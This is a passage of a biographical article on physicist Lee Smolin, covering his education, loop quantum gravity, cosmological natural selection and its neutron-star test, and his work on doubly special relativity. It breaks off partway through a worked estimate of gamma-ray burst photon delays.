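# Lee Smolin: his career in physics and how he came to write about minds and machines

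## Education and first research posts, 1955 to the early 1980s

Lee Smolin (born 1955) is an American theoretical physicist who helped invent loop quantum gravity, an attempt to apply quantum rules to the geometry of space. He was also a founding faculty member of the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Waterloo, Ontario. General readers mostly know him for his books on time, the laws of nature and the state of physics. His name also comes up in debates about thinking machines because he rejects the common assumption that a brain is a kind of programmable computer.

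Smolin grew up in Cincinnati, where he was a mediocre high school student and dropped out. According to the reference entry *Smolin, Lee 1955-*, he played in a short-lived rock band and tried to sell swimming-pool covers shaped like geodesic domes, the light shells built from triangles that the designer Buckminster Fuller had made famous. The domes led him to the mathematics of curved surfaces, which Einstein had used in his theory of gravity.

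Smolin described what came next to the science journalist John Horgan, in *Troublemaker Lee Smolin Says Physics–and Its Laws–Must Evolve*, a 2015 interview for *Scientific American*. One spring evening when he was 17 and planning to study architecture, he read Einstein's autobiographical notes. He took from them that quantum mechanics was unfinished, and that finishing it would have to include uniting it with general relativity. He decided there and then to become a theoretical physicist and work on those two problems. He knew people who were better at mathematics, he recalled, but thought he might still have a small chance of discovering something. (He turned 17 on June 6, 1972 and was at college that autumn, so if he has his age right the evening fell within about two weeks of his birthday.)

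He then read whatever he could find by Einstein, then Newton, the physicist-philosopher Ernst Mach and the founders of quantum mechanics, all before he took a formal physics course. Smolin told Horgan that this reading gave him his own sense of direction and made what was popular in a given decade seem less important than the centuries-long effort to understand space, time and matter. During this time out of school, he worked as a sheet-metal apprentice in Los Angeles and spent his lunch breaks writing in a notebook. In the Perimeter Institute's *PI Podcast S02E02 Lee Smolin transcript*, he says he wrote one day that he wanted to know what the universe is, what life is in light of that answer, and what a human being is in light of both.

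### Making sense of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the theory of atoms and particles. Its central object is the wave function, $\psi$, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of a system. Between measurements $\psi$ changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t} = H\psi$$

Here $t$ is time, $H$ represents the system's energy, and $\hbar$ (Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$) sets the size of quantum effects. A different rule applies when someone measures where an electron is. The probability of finding it at a given place is $|\psi|^2$ there, and afterwards $\psi$ jumps to match the result.

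The probabilities agree with experiment extremely well. But the theory doesn't define measurement, so it doesn't specify when the smooth rule stops and the jump begins. A detector is made of atoms and ought to follow the Schrödinger equation like everything else. Physicists call this the measurement problem. Niels Bohr and many others responded by giving up the demand for a description of what an atom is doing when nobody measures it.

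Smolin calls himself a realist. Like Einstein, he holds that the world has properties independent of anyone's knowledge of it, and that physics should describe them. Einstein's best-known argument on the point, from a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, runs roughly as follows. A physicist prepares two particles together and lets them fly apart. By measuring one, the physicist can predict with certainty the result of the same measurement on the other, however far away it is. If nothing done to the near particle can instantly disturb the distant one, the distant particle must have had the property all along. Since $\psi$ does not contain that property, $\psi$ is an incomplete description.

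Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, was already a "completion" of quantum mechanics, meaning a theory that supplies what is missing from it. In pilot-wave theory, particles have definite positions at all times and a wave guides their motion. Smolin came across de Broglie's work, in French, in the physics library of the University of Cincinnati soon after the evening he spent reading Einstein. In his 2019 book *Einstein's Unfinished Revolution*, he wrote that he could still picture the page with the equation linking a particle's wavelength to its momentum, $\lambda = h/p$. *as real as it gets*, a review in Physics World, described him as particularly good on the theory's strengths and weaknesses.

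John Bell showed in 1964 that if such a theory adds hidden properties to the particles and still reproduces the quantum predictions, it must (under quite mild assumptions) be nonlocal. This means that what happens here can affect what happens far away without delay. A realist of this sort therefore has to abandon the step in Einstein's argument that looked safest, the assumption that the distant particle is not disturbed.

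### Uniting it with gravity

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is a theory of gravity without a gravitational force. Matter and energy curve space and time, and the curvature in turn guides how matter moves. The Earth follows the straightest path open to it through a spacetime that the Sun has bent. In symbols:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes curvature, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of matter. $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, and $c$ is the speed of light.

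Physicists can usually use one theory and ignore the other, but the two conflict when a problem needs both. A quantum object can be in a superposition, with its wave function spread over two places. If that object is heavy enough for its gravity to matter, the right side of Einstein's equation no longer has a single value, while the left side still describes one geometry. Either geometry must follow quantum rules too, or quantum mechanics must change when gravity becomes important.

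Time is a further problem. The $t$ in the Schrödinger equation is the reading of a clock that is outside the system and unaffected by it. General relativity has no such clock, because matter affects the rate at which time passes. When theorists apply quantum rules to the whole universe, they get an equation of the form $H\Psi = 0$, which has no $t$. Smolin (2013) explained in *Think About Nature* that the usual hope was that time would emerge once the universe grew large, as temperature emerges from the motion of many molecules. He worked on equations of this kind for years before he began to doubt that it would.

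The size at which these conflicts should become unavoidable follows from the constants in the two theories:

- $G \approx 6.67\times10^{-11}\ \mathrm{m^3\,kg^{-1}\,s^{-2}}$, the strength of gravity
- $\hbar \approx 1.05\times10^{-34}\ \mathrm{kg\,m^2\,s^{-1}}$, the size of quantum effects
- $c \approx 3.00\times10^{8}\ \mathrm{m\,s^{-1}}$, the speed of light

Multiply powers of them together, $G^a\hbar^b c^d$, and ask for a length. The kilograms cancel only if $a = b$. The seconds then cancel only if $d = -3a$. What is left is metres to the power $2a$, so $a$ must be one half, and the result is the Planck length:

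$$\ell_P = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar G}{c^3}} \approx 1.6\times10^{-35}\ \text{metres}$$

A proton is about $10^{20}$ times wider than the Planck length, $\ell_P$. The matching energy, $\hbar c/\ell_P$, is about $1.2\times10^{19}$ GeV, roughly a million billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Physicists call this length and energy the Planck scale.

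A short physical argument suggests that something does happen at the Planck length, which units alone cannot prove. In quantum mechanics, locating something within a distance $L$ requires a probe with energy of about $\hbar c/L$, and that energy gravitates. If the energy is squeezed into a region of size $L$, and $L$ is about the Planck length, general relativity predicts that the probe will collapse into a black hole and hide whatever it was meant to reveal. The ordinary notion of ever smaller distances therefore seems to stop making sense at that scale.

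Smolin told Horgan that this kind of dimensional analysis proves that some phenomena require a union of gravity and quantum physics, and that experiments can reach them. The second claim is more optimistic, because no foreseeable accelerator comes close. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as a minute effect on light that builds up over billions of years of travel. Smolin pointed out that the Fermi satellite's observations of gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions, had already ruled out some possible effects of this sort.

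The obvious way to start on the problem was to treat gravity like any other force. Theorists could write the geometry of spacetime as flat space plus a small ripple, $g_{\mu\nu} = \eta_{\mu\nu} + h_{\mu\nu}$, and apply quantum rules to the ripple. This works well for weak gravity at low energies. Near the Planck scale, the calculations produce infinities, and removing them requires infinitely many new constants that only experiment could fix, so the method loses its predictive power.

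The split also has a conceptual fault. It treats the flat part, $\eta_{\mu\nu}$, as a fixed background, and the main lesson of general relativity was that there is no fixed background. Smolin is convinced that a theory should not assume a fixed space and time in which things happen. This requirement is called background independence, and much of his later work depends on it. It is a judgement about what the final theory should look like rather than a theorem. A physicist can reasonably reply that the flat background is a calculating device that will drop out of the finished theory.

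### Hampshire College

Smolin had not planned on Hampshire College, in Amherst, Massachusetts. He drove there, *Smolin, Lee 1955-* relates, so that someone else could attend an admissions interview, got talking to a physics instructor and put in an application of his own. The college was very new. It dated from 1965 and had admitted its first class five years later, and, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) described it, students chose their own path through their studies and received other forms of evaluation in place of letter grades. The alumni page Hampshire College's *Lee Smolin 72F* indicates that he entered in the fall of 1972. It is easy to see how a dropout who had been teaching himself from Einstein's papers might fit in there. (Hampshire's trustees have since voted to close the college permanently after the fall 2026 semester.)

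In December 1972 one of Smolin's teachers suggested that he drop in on the Sixth Texas Symposium on Relativistic Astrophysics, held in midtown Manhattan, and told him to break the ice by asking people what they were working on. Smolin (2019) recalled in *The Hole Truth* that he practised the question on the subway. The first person he met, a young Texan named Lane Hughston, took him to lunch and taught him twistor theory, which describes the geometry of space and time in terms of rays of light. Over the following days he met the theory's inventor, Roger Penrose, and heard lectures by many of the leading physicists of the time.

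At college he also had what he described to Horgan as a "brief flirtation" with neuroscience, the only alternative to physics that ever attracted him. It did not amount to training in the field, which is relevant to his later remarks about brains and computers.

### Harvard and Feynman's advice

After taking his BA in 1975, Smolin went to Harvard, where he completed his PhD in 1979. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lee Smolin* gives his thesis title as *What is the Problem of Quantum Gravity?* Both that page and *Lee Smolin* in the physics database INSPIRE list Sidney Coleman and Stanley Deser as his advisers.

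Coleman and Deser brought complementary expertise to the subject. Coleman was one of the great teachers of quantum field theory, the framework that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and underlies all of particle physics. Smolin wanted to learn it as part of a "grand plan", according to the catalogue summary of the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Lee Smolin* (2021). Deser was an expert on gravity. With Richard Arnowitt and Charles Misner, he had rewritten general relativity as a theory of space changing from moment to moment, the form that leads to $H\Psi = 0$. In 1974 he and Peter van Nieuwenhuizen had shown that the persistent infinities appear when gravity is combined with electromagnetism. Studying with both men gave Smolin good reason to ask exactly what the problem was before proposing a solution.

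When Smolin entered particle physics in the mid-1970s, physicists in the field had recently had a series of major successes, mostly by calculating and setting philosophical questions aside. He told the Perimeter Institute podcast in 2022 that he had thought this approach was failing ever since he entered the field. Hindsight may have shaped his account, but his choice of thesis topic is at least consistent with it.

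While Smolin was a graduate student, he got some advice from Richard Feynman, whom he regards as the hero of that pragmatic generation. Feynman told him that there are things everybody believes but nobody can demonstrate. A young physicist can waste a career trying to prove one of them, and will probably fail if a lot of smart people already have. The alternative is to investigate whether everybody is wrong. Smolin has said that he often recalls this advice, and he used it to explain why he eventually questioned the disappearance of time from quantum gravity.

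The rule is not infallible. At the time, Feynman doubted confinement, the belief that quarks, the constituents of protons, can never be found alone, and Smolin concedes that Feynman was probably wrong. On another occasion, which Smolin does not date, Feynman warned him that quantum gravity would force him to do crazy things, and urged him to think about nature rather than the properties of equations. Feynman told him to always keep in mind "a question that an experiment could resolve", which is a demanding standard in quantum gravity because its natural scale is far beyond the reach of any laboratory.

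### Princeton, Santa Barbara and Chicago

Smolin spent the next five years in short research posts. The Perimeter Institute's *Lee Smolin*, a staff profile, lists them:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| 1980–81 | Institute for Theoretical Physics, Santa Barbara |
| 1981–83 | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| 1983–84 | Enrico Fermi Institute, University of Chicago |

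His papers on gravity from this period tried methods that had succeeded elsewhere in particle physics. In "Quantum Gravity on a Lattice" (1979), he replaced continuous spacetime with a grid of points, as others had done to study the force between quarks. In "A Fixed Point for Quantum Gravity" (1982), he explored the idea that the strength of gravity might settle to a constant value at very high energies. If it did, a finite number of measurements would determine the theory, and its infinities would not be a problem.

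From the early 1980s he also worked on Einstein's other problem, proposing a series of hidden-variables theories, which add unseen properties to the quantum description so that each event has a definite cause. A 1983 preprint from Princeton is titled "Derivation of Quantum Mechanics from a Deterministic Nonlocal Hidden Variable Theory". The theory is nonlocal because of Bell's result. In such a theory the underlying laws are deterministic, and probabilities arise because nobody can see the hidden variables, much as the pressure of a gas summarises the motion of molecules that nobody tracks individually.

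The hard part is showing that the averages match the predictions of quantum mechanics, and then finding a case where they do not. Smolin told the Perimeter Institute podcast that the real question for any deeper theory is whether it makes a testable prediction that differs from ordinary quantum mechanics. None of his early proposals won general acceptance, and he kept devising new ones for decades.

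Two people he met in these years mattered to him later. The American Institute of Physics summary describes his relationship with Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar at Chicago as formative. As a young man, Chandrasekhar had calculated the maximum mass of a white dwarf star. He published a large treatise on the mathematics of black holes in 1983 and shared that year's Nobel Prize in physics. The other was Abhay Ashtekar, an Indian relativist. The summary mentions their meeting just before Smolin's time in Santa Barbara, whereas *Smolin, Lee 1955-* dates it to a 1986 workshop there. The earlier date seems more likely, since the summary follows Smolin's own account, and the workshop may be where they began working together. Smolin had left Chicago in 1984 to become an assistant professor at Yale.

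## Yale, Syracuse and Penn State: loop quantum gravity and evolving universes

Smolin spent the next 17 years in three American physics departments. The Perimeter Institute profile lists him as an assistant professor at Yale from 1984 to 1988, an associate and then full professor at Syracuse until 1993, and a professor at Penn State until 2001. At Yale, he and Ted Jacobson found exact solutions to an equation of quantum gravity, and he began a long collaboration with the Italian physicist Carlo Rovelli. At Syracuse, he and Rovelli turned the solutions into a general method, and he published his idea that universes evolve. At Penn State, according to a University of Waterloo biography, he helped found the Center for Gravitational Physics and Geometry. His best-known result, that area and volume come in discrete steps, dates from his time there, as does his first book for general readers.

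### Gravity in the language of particle forces

Loop quantum gravity does not split spacetime into a flat background and a ripple. Abhay Ashtekar made this approach practical in 1986 by rewriting general relativity in the mathematical language physicists use for the forces between particles.

Theories of those forces use a pair of fields. One resembles the electric field. The other, called a connection, determines how a particle's internal state turns as the particle moves from place to place. Ashtekar found a matching pair for gravity. His connection, $A$, determines how the axis of a spinning particle turns as it travels along a path, and his electric-type field, $E$, contains the information about lengths, areas and volumes. The timeless equation $H\Psi = 0$ then takes a short form:

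$$\epsilon^{ijk}\,E^a_i\,E^b_j\,F_{ab\,k}\,\Psi = 0$$

Here $F$ is the curvature of the connection, the counterpart of a magnetic field. The letters $a$ and $b$ label directions in space, and $i$, $j$ and $k$ label internal directions. The symbol $\epsilon$ supplies plus and minus signs, and a repeated letter means adding up the terms for all its values. The older version contained ratios and square roots of the geometry, and nobody knew an exact solution to it.

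Jacobson and Smolin looked for solutions built from closed loops, which particle physicists already used to study quarks. Imagine carrying a spinning particle once around a loop $\alpha$. The connection turns its axis along the way, and a single number summarises the net turn:

$$W_\alpha[A] = \mathrm{Tr}\,P\exp\oint_\alpha A$$

($P\exp$ combines the small turns in the order in which they happen, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ extracts a number from the result.)

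In the quantum theory, $E$ measures how $\Psi$ changes with $A$. Each $E$ acting on $W_\alpha$ produces an arrow along the loop, $\dot\alpha^a$, so the equation contains $\dot\alpha^a\dot\alpha^b F_{ab}$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the product of the arrows unchanged but reverses the sign of $F$, so the sum equals minus itself and must be zero. Jacobson and Smolin showed in 1988 that any smooth loop that never crosses itself gives an exact solution. Smolin later described solving these equations, first with Jacobson and then with Rovelli, as the main root of his work on quantum gravity.

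Ashtekar's original connection used complex numbers, which makes it hard to guarantee that areas are real numbers. Most researchers now use a real version that Fernando Barbero introduced, although it requires a more complicated equation.

### From loops to spin networks

Jacobson and Smolin's loops still had definite positions, whereas in general relativity a position has meaning only in relation to other things. Rovelli and Smolin dealt with this in papers of 1988 and 1990 by treating the quantum state as a function of loops, $\Psi(\alpha)$, which assigns a number to every loop. They required the number to stay the same however one slides or stretches the loop without cutting it, so it depends only on how the loop is knotted. The loops therefore describe space itself, rather than sitting in a space that is already there.

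However, loop states overlap, so the same physical state can be written in several ways. Spin networks, which Roger Penrose had invented in an earlier attempt at a quantum description of space, removed this redundancy. Rovelli and Smolin's *Discreteness of Area and Volume in Quantum Gravity* (1995) uses a version in which a spin network is a graph with three edges meeting at every node and a positive whole number $p$ on each edge. The three numbers at a node must add up to an even number, and none may exceed the sum of the other two. Edges numbered 1, 1 and 2 can meet, for example, but 1, 1 and 1 cannot. Physicists now usually label the edges by the "spin" $j = p/2$ and allow more than three to meet at a node.

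The 1995 paper used these networks to work out the result that a perfectly accurate measurement of area or volume would give. Volume at a single point is ill-defined in the quantum theory, so Rovelli and Smolin worked with finite regions. They divided a region into small boxes using an imaginary flat background geometry, let the boxes shrink, and checked that the answer didn't depend on the flat geometry they had started with.

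### The smallest area

In its present form, the formula for the area of a surface is

$$A = 8\pi\gamma\,\ell_P^2\sum\sqrt{j(j+1)}$$

- $A$ is the area of the surface.
- The sum runs over the network edges that pass through it.
- $j$ is the spin of each edge, which can be 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on.
- $\ell_P$ is the Planck length.
- $\gamma$ is the Barbero–Immirzi parameter, a positive number that the theory does not fix.

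The same square root gives the size of a spinning particle's angular momentum in ordinary quantum mechanics, because the flow of $E$ through a surface obeys the same algebra. Rovelli and Smolin's original formula was $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell_P^2\sum\sqrt{p^2+2p}$. Substituting $p = 2j$ gives $\ell_P^2\sum\sqrt{j(j+1)}$. Since then, only the factor in front has changed, because of a different convention for the Planck length and the addition of $\gamma$.

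The smallest possible area comes from one edge with $j = 1/2$. Then $\sqrt{j(j+1)} = \sqrt{3}/2$, and

$$A_{\min} = 4\pi\sqrt{3}\,\gamma\,\ell_P^2 \approx 21.8\,\gamma\,\ell_P^2$$

Calculating an area in square metres requires a value for $\gamma$, which theorists usually get from black holes. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy, a measure of its number of hidden states, is $A/4\ell_P^2$. If each $j = 1/2$ edge through the surface has two possible states, it adds $\ln 2$ to the entropy. *ER = EPR in Loop Quantum Gravity* (2025) uses a version of this argument to get $\gamma = \ln 2/(\pi\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.13$. The smallest area is then $4\ln 2\,\ell_P^2$, or about $7\times10^{-70}$ square metres, and a square centimetre would need about $10^{65}$ such edges. Other ways of counting the states give values of $\gamma$ about twice as large.

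Smolin told Horgan in 2015 that getting black hole entropy right was one of the theory's key results. That is only partly a success, since theorists choose $\gamma$ to get the right answer. More impressively, the same value works for many kinds of black hole.

Volume sits at the nodes, and also comes in steps. According to Rovelli's review *Loop Quantum Gravity*, Renate Loll corrected a numerical error in the 1995 paper's volume calculation, and Ashtekar and Jerzy Lewandowski completed the list of possible areas. In *Experimental Signatures of Quantum Gravity*, also from 1995, Smolin reported that a node has no volume unless at least four edges meet there. The correction did not change the finding of discreteness, which several groups confirmed by different methods.

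### What loop quantum gravity still lacks

Rovelli and Smolin presented the steps in area and volume as predictions, while acknowledging that nobody had proved the theory consistent. No instrument is nearly accurate enough to check these predictions. Rovelli (1998), in *Loop Quantum Gravity*, wrote that the theory had no experimental support, direct or indirect, and that its areas and volumes might or might not be physically correct. The two main open problems he named were finding the correct version of the equation for $H$ and understanding how the theory behaves at low energies, where it ought to reproduce Einstein's theory.

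In his 2015 interview with Horgan, Smolin said he thought there was a good chance that loop quantum gravity captured important aspects of the truth, and he counted the recovery of general relativity among its achievements. But he also said that it lacked key ideas, some technical and others about the role of time, and that it lacked "a clean way to connect its basic result" with definite experimental predictions.

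Loop quantum gravity recovers general relativity less fully than Smolin made it sound. *Nonlocal correlations for semiclassical states in loop quantum gravity* (2025) reports that the theory's equations reduce to Einstein's in highly symmetric cases, such as simple models of the whole universe, but that whether they do so for spacetimes in general is still an open question. Those models matter a good deal to the field because, as Ashtekar and Bianchi (2021) explain in *A Short Review of Loop Quantum Gravity*, much of its effort goes into extreme conditions such as those near the big bang.

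*Field Theoretic Aspects of Gravity From Direct Action to Quantum Fields*, a July 2026 overview of gravity research, describes loop quantum gravity as promising in situations where quantum gravity should be essential, such as black holes. It also notes that there are well-known ambiguities in how to build the quantum theory, and that a very different approach starts from the same field description of gravity. It is hard to see what could decide between the two approaches without an experiment.

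### Universes that reproduce

Cosmological natural selection began as a side project. For years Smolin didn't notice that it conflicted with his main work, in which time was supposed to emerge from timeless laws. The conflict later helped persuade him that time is fundamental.

The idea started with a remark about string theory, the rival approach in which particles and gravity arise from tiny vibrating strings. String theory needs extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see, and the way they curl determines which particles and forces exist. In 1986 Andrew Strominger found a vast number of new ways to do it. Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, quotes his verdict: "All predictive power seems to have been lost." Strominger told Smolin that it wasn't even worth trying to connect the theory to experiment, because some version would match whatever the experiment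 found. (Smolin remembered this in 2013 as happening in about 1988.)

Smolin wondered what could select one set of laws from such a catalogue. The standard model of particle physics contains about thirty numbers, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, that physicists have to measure because the theory doesn't predict them. Many of these numbers seem to lie in the narrow ranges that allow long-lived stars and complex chemistry. Some physicists explain this with the anthropic principle, which holds that there are many universes with random constants and that we naturally find ourselves in one where we can live. Smolin objected that nobody can check claims about these other universes, so a theorist can assume whatever gives the desired answer. He turned instead to biology, where natural selection had already explained improbable structures in a testable way.

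His 1992 proposal works as follows.

1. **Reproduction.** General relativity predicts that matter inside a black hole collapses to infinite density. Smolin supposed that quantum effects stop the collapse and turn it into the expansion of a new universe, hidden from the old one.
2. **Variation.** The constants of the new universe differ slightly and at random from those of its parent.
3. **Selection.** Universes whose constants lead to more black holes have more offspring, so after many generations their constants become the common ones.

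Differences in the number of offspring are enough for selection here, with no struggle for resources. If one kind of universe makes 100 black holes and another makes 110, and the offspring are always of the same kind as the parent, the ratio of the second kind to the first grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 generations.

Parts of this were not new. John Wheeler suggested in the 1960s that collapsing matter might bounce into new universes with altered constants. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes a scenario, published by the philosopher Quentin Smith in 1990, in which some black holes produce universes. Smolin's important addition was that the constants change only slightly, so new universes resemble their parents, as natural selection requires.

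Cosmological natural selection predicts that almost any small change in our universe's constants should leave the number of black holes the same or reduce it. Smolin stressed in *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006) that this applies only to small changes, because a very different universe might make far more black holes.

He also proposed a reason why the constants favour carbon. Most black holes form from massive stars, and massive stars form in very cold clouds of gas. Carbon monoxide cools those clouds by radiating away their heat, and carbon dust and ice shield them from ultraviolet light. On this account, the constants suit carbon because carbon helps to make black holes, and life is a by-product.

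*The Life of the Cosmos* (1997) presented the hypothesis to general readers. Smolin later pointed to a passage in which he had expected a small cosmological constant (the term in Einstein's equations that makes the universe's expansion accelerate) and a mass for the neutrino. Evidence for both came in 1998. The reasoning on the cosmological constant was that too large a value would prevent galaxies, and with them most black holes, from forming, while any value below that threshold would allow about the same number of black holes. The constant in a typical universe should therefore be not far below the threshold. This gives the hypothesis some support, but Steven Weinberg had made a similar prediction a decade earlier from randomly varying universes, so it doesn't single out Smolin's mechanism.

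### The neutron-star test

The sharpest prediction concerns neutron stars, the city-sized remnants that some massive stars leave when they explode. A remnant above a certain mass cannot support itself and becomes a black hole, so a lower mass limit should mean more black holes.

The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown had argued that the limit depends on the mass of the strange quark. If this quark is light enough, particles called kaons, which contain it, accumulate in the star's core and replace electrons. The core then resists compression less and collapses more easily. Changing the strange quark's mass has little effect on ordinary stars or chemistry, so if Smolin is right, the mass should already have the value that gives the low limit. He wrote in *Cosmology as a Problem in Critical Phenomena* (1995) that a single neutron star above the limit would be strong evidence against the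 theory.

Bethe and Brown's calculations put the limit at about 1.5 or 1.6 times the mass of the Sun, and Smolin at first used 1.6. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories of quantum gravity* (1997), he was more cautious about what would count as a refutation. He wrote that any star above 1.5 solar masses would trouble anyone who fully trusted the calculations, and that a star of 2.5 would certainly be enough to refute the hypothesis. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), Brown, Lee and Rho argued that a star heavier than about 2 solar masses would seriously undermine both the kaon calculations and Smolin's hypothesis.

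Then astronomers measured a neutron star of 1.97 solar masses, which ruled out Smolin's original limit of 1.6. In 2012 he raised the limit to 2, citing newer calculations of kaon cores that gave a range of results up to that figure. The reason was legitimate, but the change also rescued the hypothesis and weakened the test, because neutron stars without kaons can have similar masses. When he told Horgan in 2015 that his 1992 predictions had held up, he gave the limit as 2 rather than 1.6.

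The heaviest well-studied pulsars (neutron stars that emit regular pulses) now look like this:

| Pulsar | Mass in solar masses | Method |
|---|---|---|
| J1614−2230 | 1.937 ± 0.014 | Radio timing |
| J0740+6620 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | Radio timing |
| J1810+1744 | 2.11 ± 0.04 | Light from companion star |
| J1653−0158 | 2.15 ± 0.16 | Light from companion star |
| J1311−3430 | 2.22 ± 0.10 | Light from companion star |
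| J0952−0607 | 2.35 ± 0.11 | Light from companion star |

*Generalized Non-linear Bayesian Pulsar Timing with Enterprise* (Kaiser, Hazboun and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for J0740+6620, and *PSR J0952-0607* (Romani, Beleznay and colleagues, 2025) gives the others. Radio timing, the more reliable method, uses the slight delay of the pulses as they pass through the companion's gravity. It gives no clear violation, since J0740+6620 is only one error bar above 2.

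J0952−0607 is about three error bars above the revised limit. The estimate of its mass depends on a model of how the pulsar heats its companion star, and on velocity measurements of that very faint star, which took some judgement to interpret. Romani and colleagues caution that optical data had put another pulsar, J0348+0432, at 2.01 ± 0.04 solar masses, but radio timing has since lowered that to 1.806 ± 0.037. From all the pulsars together, they find with roughly 99.7% confidence that the maximum mass of a neutron star is above 2.12. Radio timing alone puts it above 1.93 at the same confidence. So the revised limit has probably failed too, though a cautious reader could wait for another measurement.

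Even if the prediction clearly failed, Smolin's hypothesis might survive. The prediction assumes that Bethe and Brown were right about kaons. A heavy neutron star could mean that they were wrong, in which case changing the strange quark's mass might not produce more black holes. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes formed by dark matter-seeded stellar collapse* (2024) similarly calls the bound blurry, because lowering the limit would add few black holes to the total, and perhaps none. These uncertainties protect the hypothesis from refutation, but they also remove much of its appeal, which was that astronomers could prove it wrong.

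### Susskind's objection

Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, raised a different problem in 2004. Many cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In some versions, inflation always continues somewhere, and new universes keep forming in it like bubbles. In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, Susskind argued that this "eternal inflation" would produce universes far more efficiently than black holes do. By Smolin's logic, we should then live in the kind of universe that inflates best, with the largest possible cosmological constant, but we plainly don't.

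Smolin replied in 2006 that both processes could operate at once. He argued that the same predictions follow for universes with a very long line of black-hole ancestors, because selection has had time to work among them, however many bubble universes exist elsewhere. He added that this required no new assumption, because his hypothesis already assumed that our universe has such an ancestry.

The reply shows that eternal inflation and cosmological natural selection are compatible. It gives no reason to think that our universe belongs to the group with a long line of ancestors if universes of the other kind are vastly more numerous, so that assumption would have to be justified by successful predictions. The reply also does not address Susskind's doubt about heredity. A bounce would involve enormous energies, and he compared the idea that the constants come through almost unchanged to rolling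 a bowling ball up a very high mountain and expecting it to come down in one particular valley out of $10^{120}$.

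## The Perimeter Institute: founding, the string theory dispute, honours and the 2026 pause

Smolin left his professorship at Penn State in 2001 for the Perimeter Institute, which did not yet have its own building. The institute dates from 1999, when Howard Burton, who had a physics PhD and wanted to leave Wall Street, wrote to about 20 chief executives in his search for a new job. One was Mike Lazaridis, whose company, Research In Motion, made the BlackBerry. He wanted to spend some of his fortune on theoretical physics, and Burton became the institute's first director. Lazaridis's initial gift, announced in October 2000, was $100 million, and two of his business colleagues added $10 million each.

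The Perimeter Institute's history of its early years lists nine original scientists. Smolin and Fotini Markopoulou worked on quantum gravity, Robert Myers on string theory, and Michele Mosca and Raymond Laflamme on quantum information. The other four were postdoctoral researchers, two in quantum gravity and two in string theory. They worked in a former post office that had since been a restaurant and still had its bar. Smolin and Lucien Hardy, who studies the foundations of quantum mechanics, had offices at opposite ends of the bar.

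Smolin helped to bring people to the institute. Hardy was happy at Oxford and had no intention of moving until he visited and met Smolin and the other founders. Laurent Freidel, then teaching in Lyon, first heard about the institute from Smolin and later joined its permanent faculty. Freidel has since credited Smolin with constantly reinforcing the institute's mixture of orthodox and unorthodox approaches. He was speaking at a celebration of Smolin's birthday, so the praise may be generous, but the early appointments fit the description, since few physics departments at the time were hiring people to think about what quantum mechanics means.

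### A second constant for special relativity

Smolin had spent part of 1999 to 2001 as a visiting professor at Imperial College London, where João Magueijo worked on theories in which the speed of light varies. They worked together on a puzzle about the Planck length, the scale at which space becomes discrete in loop quantum gravity. In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity, an object is shorter for an observer it moves past than for one moving with it. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether something is smaller than the Planck length, and it is unclear whose measurement determines where the new physics begins.

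One answer is that nature has a preferred state of rest, which would mean giving up a principle that goes back to Galileo. In *Lorentz invariance with an invariant energy scale* (2001), Magueijo and Smolin instead changed the rules for converting one observer's measurements of energy and momentum into another's. Under their rules, all observers agree on the Planck energy, $E_P$, as well as on the speed of light, as they do in ordinary relativity.

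The rule for light shows how this works. Suppose one observer measures a photon's energy as $E$, and another, moving towards the source, would ordinarily measure it as $D$ times larger. The new rule gives the second observer's result, $E'$, as

$$\frac{1}{E'} - \frac{1}{E_P} = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{E} - \frac{1}{E_P}\right)$$

If $E$ is tiny compared with $E_P$, this reduces to the usual $E' = DE$. If $E = E_P$, both sides are zero and every observer measures $E_P$. In between, the energy rises more slowly than usual. With $D = 2$, a photon with half the Planck energy would ordinarily reach $E_P$, but here it reaches only two thirds of $E_P$, and it stays below $E_P$ however fast the observer moves.

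The same rule cannot apply to large objects. A grain of matter weighing about 22 micrograms already has the Planck energy in its mass, and a football has far more. Magueijo and Smolin therefore restricted the rule to fundamental particles, and later proposed a separate one for objects made of many particles. Physicists still argue about whether this can be done consistently.

They did not claim that the general idea was new. Giovanni Amelino-Camelia had already proposed a theory of relativity with two fixed quantities, now known as "doubly special relativity", and the Soviet physicist Vladimir Fock had used similar mathematics decades earlier.

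In the 2001 version, light of every energy travels at the same speed. Magueijo and Smolin (2002), in *Generalized Lorentz invariance with an invariant energy scale*, described a family of such theories, including some in which the speed depends on energy. The work was partly motivated by cosmic rays that seemed too energetic to have crossed space without losing energy to the faint radiation that fills it. That reason has weakened, because by 2008 two large detector arrays had found that the number of cosmic rays falls steeply at about the energy expected from standard physics.

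### Timing light from gamma-ray bursts

An energy-dependent speed of light is much easier to test than a discrete area. If a photon is slower than low-energy light by a fraction $E/E_P$, it arrives late by about that fraction of its travel time, $T$. The fraction is tiny, but $T$ can be billions of years.

On May 10, 2009, the Fermi satellite detected a photon of 31 GeV from a short gamma-ray burst, GRB 090510. Its light had travelled for about 7.3 billion years, or $2.3\times10^{17}$ seconds, so

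$$\Delta t \approx \frac{E}{E_P}\,T = \frac{31\ \text{GeV}}{1.22\times10^{19}\ \text{GeV}}\times 2.3\times10^{17}\ \text{s} \approx 0.6\ \text{seconds}$$

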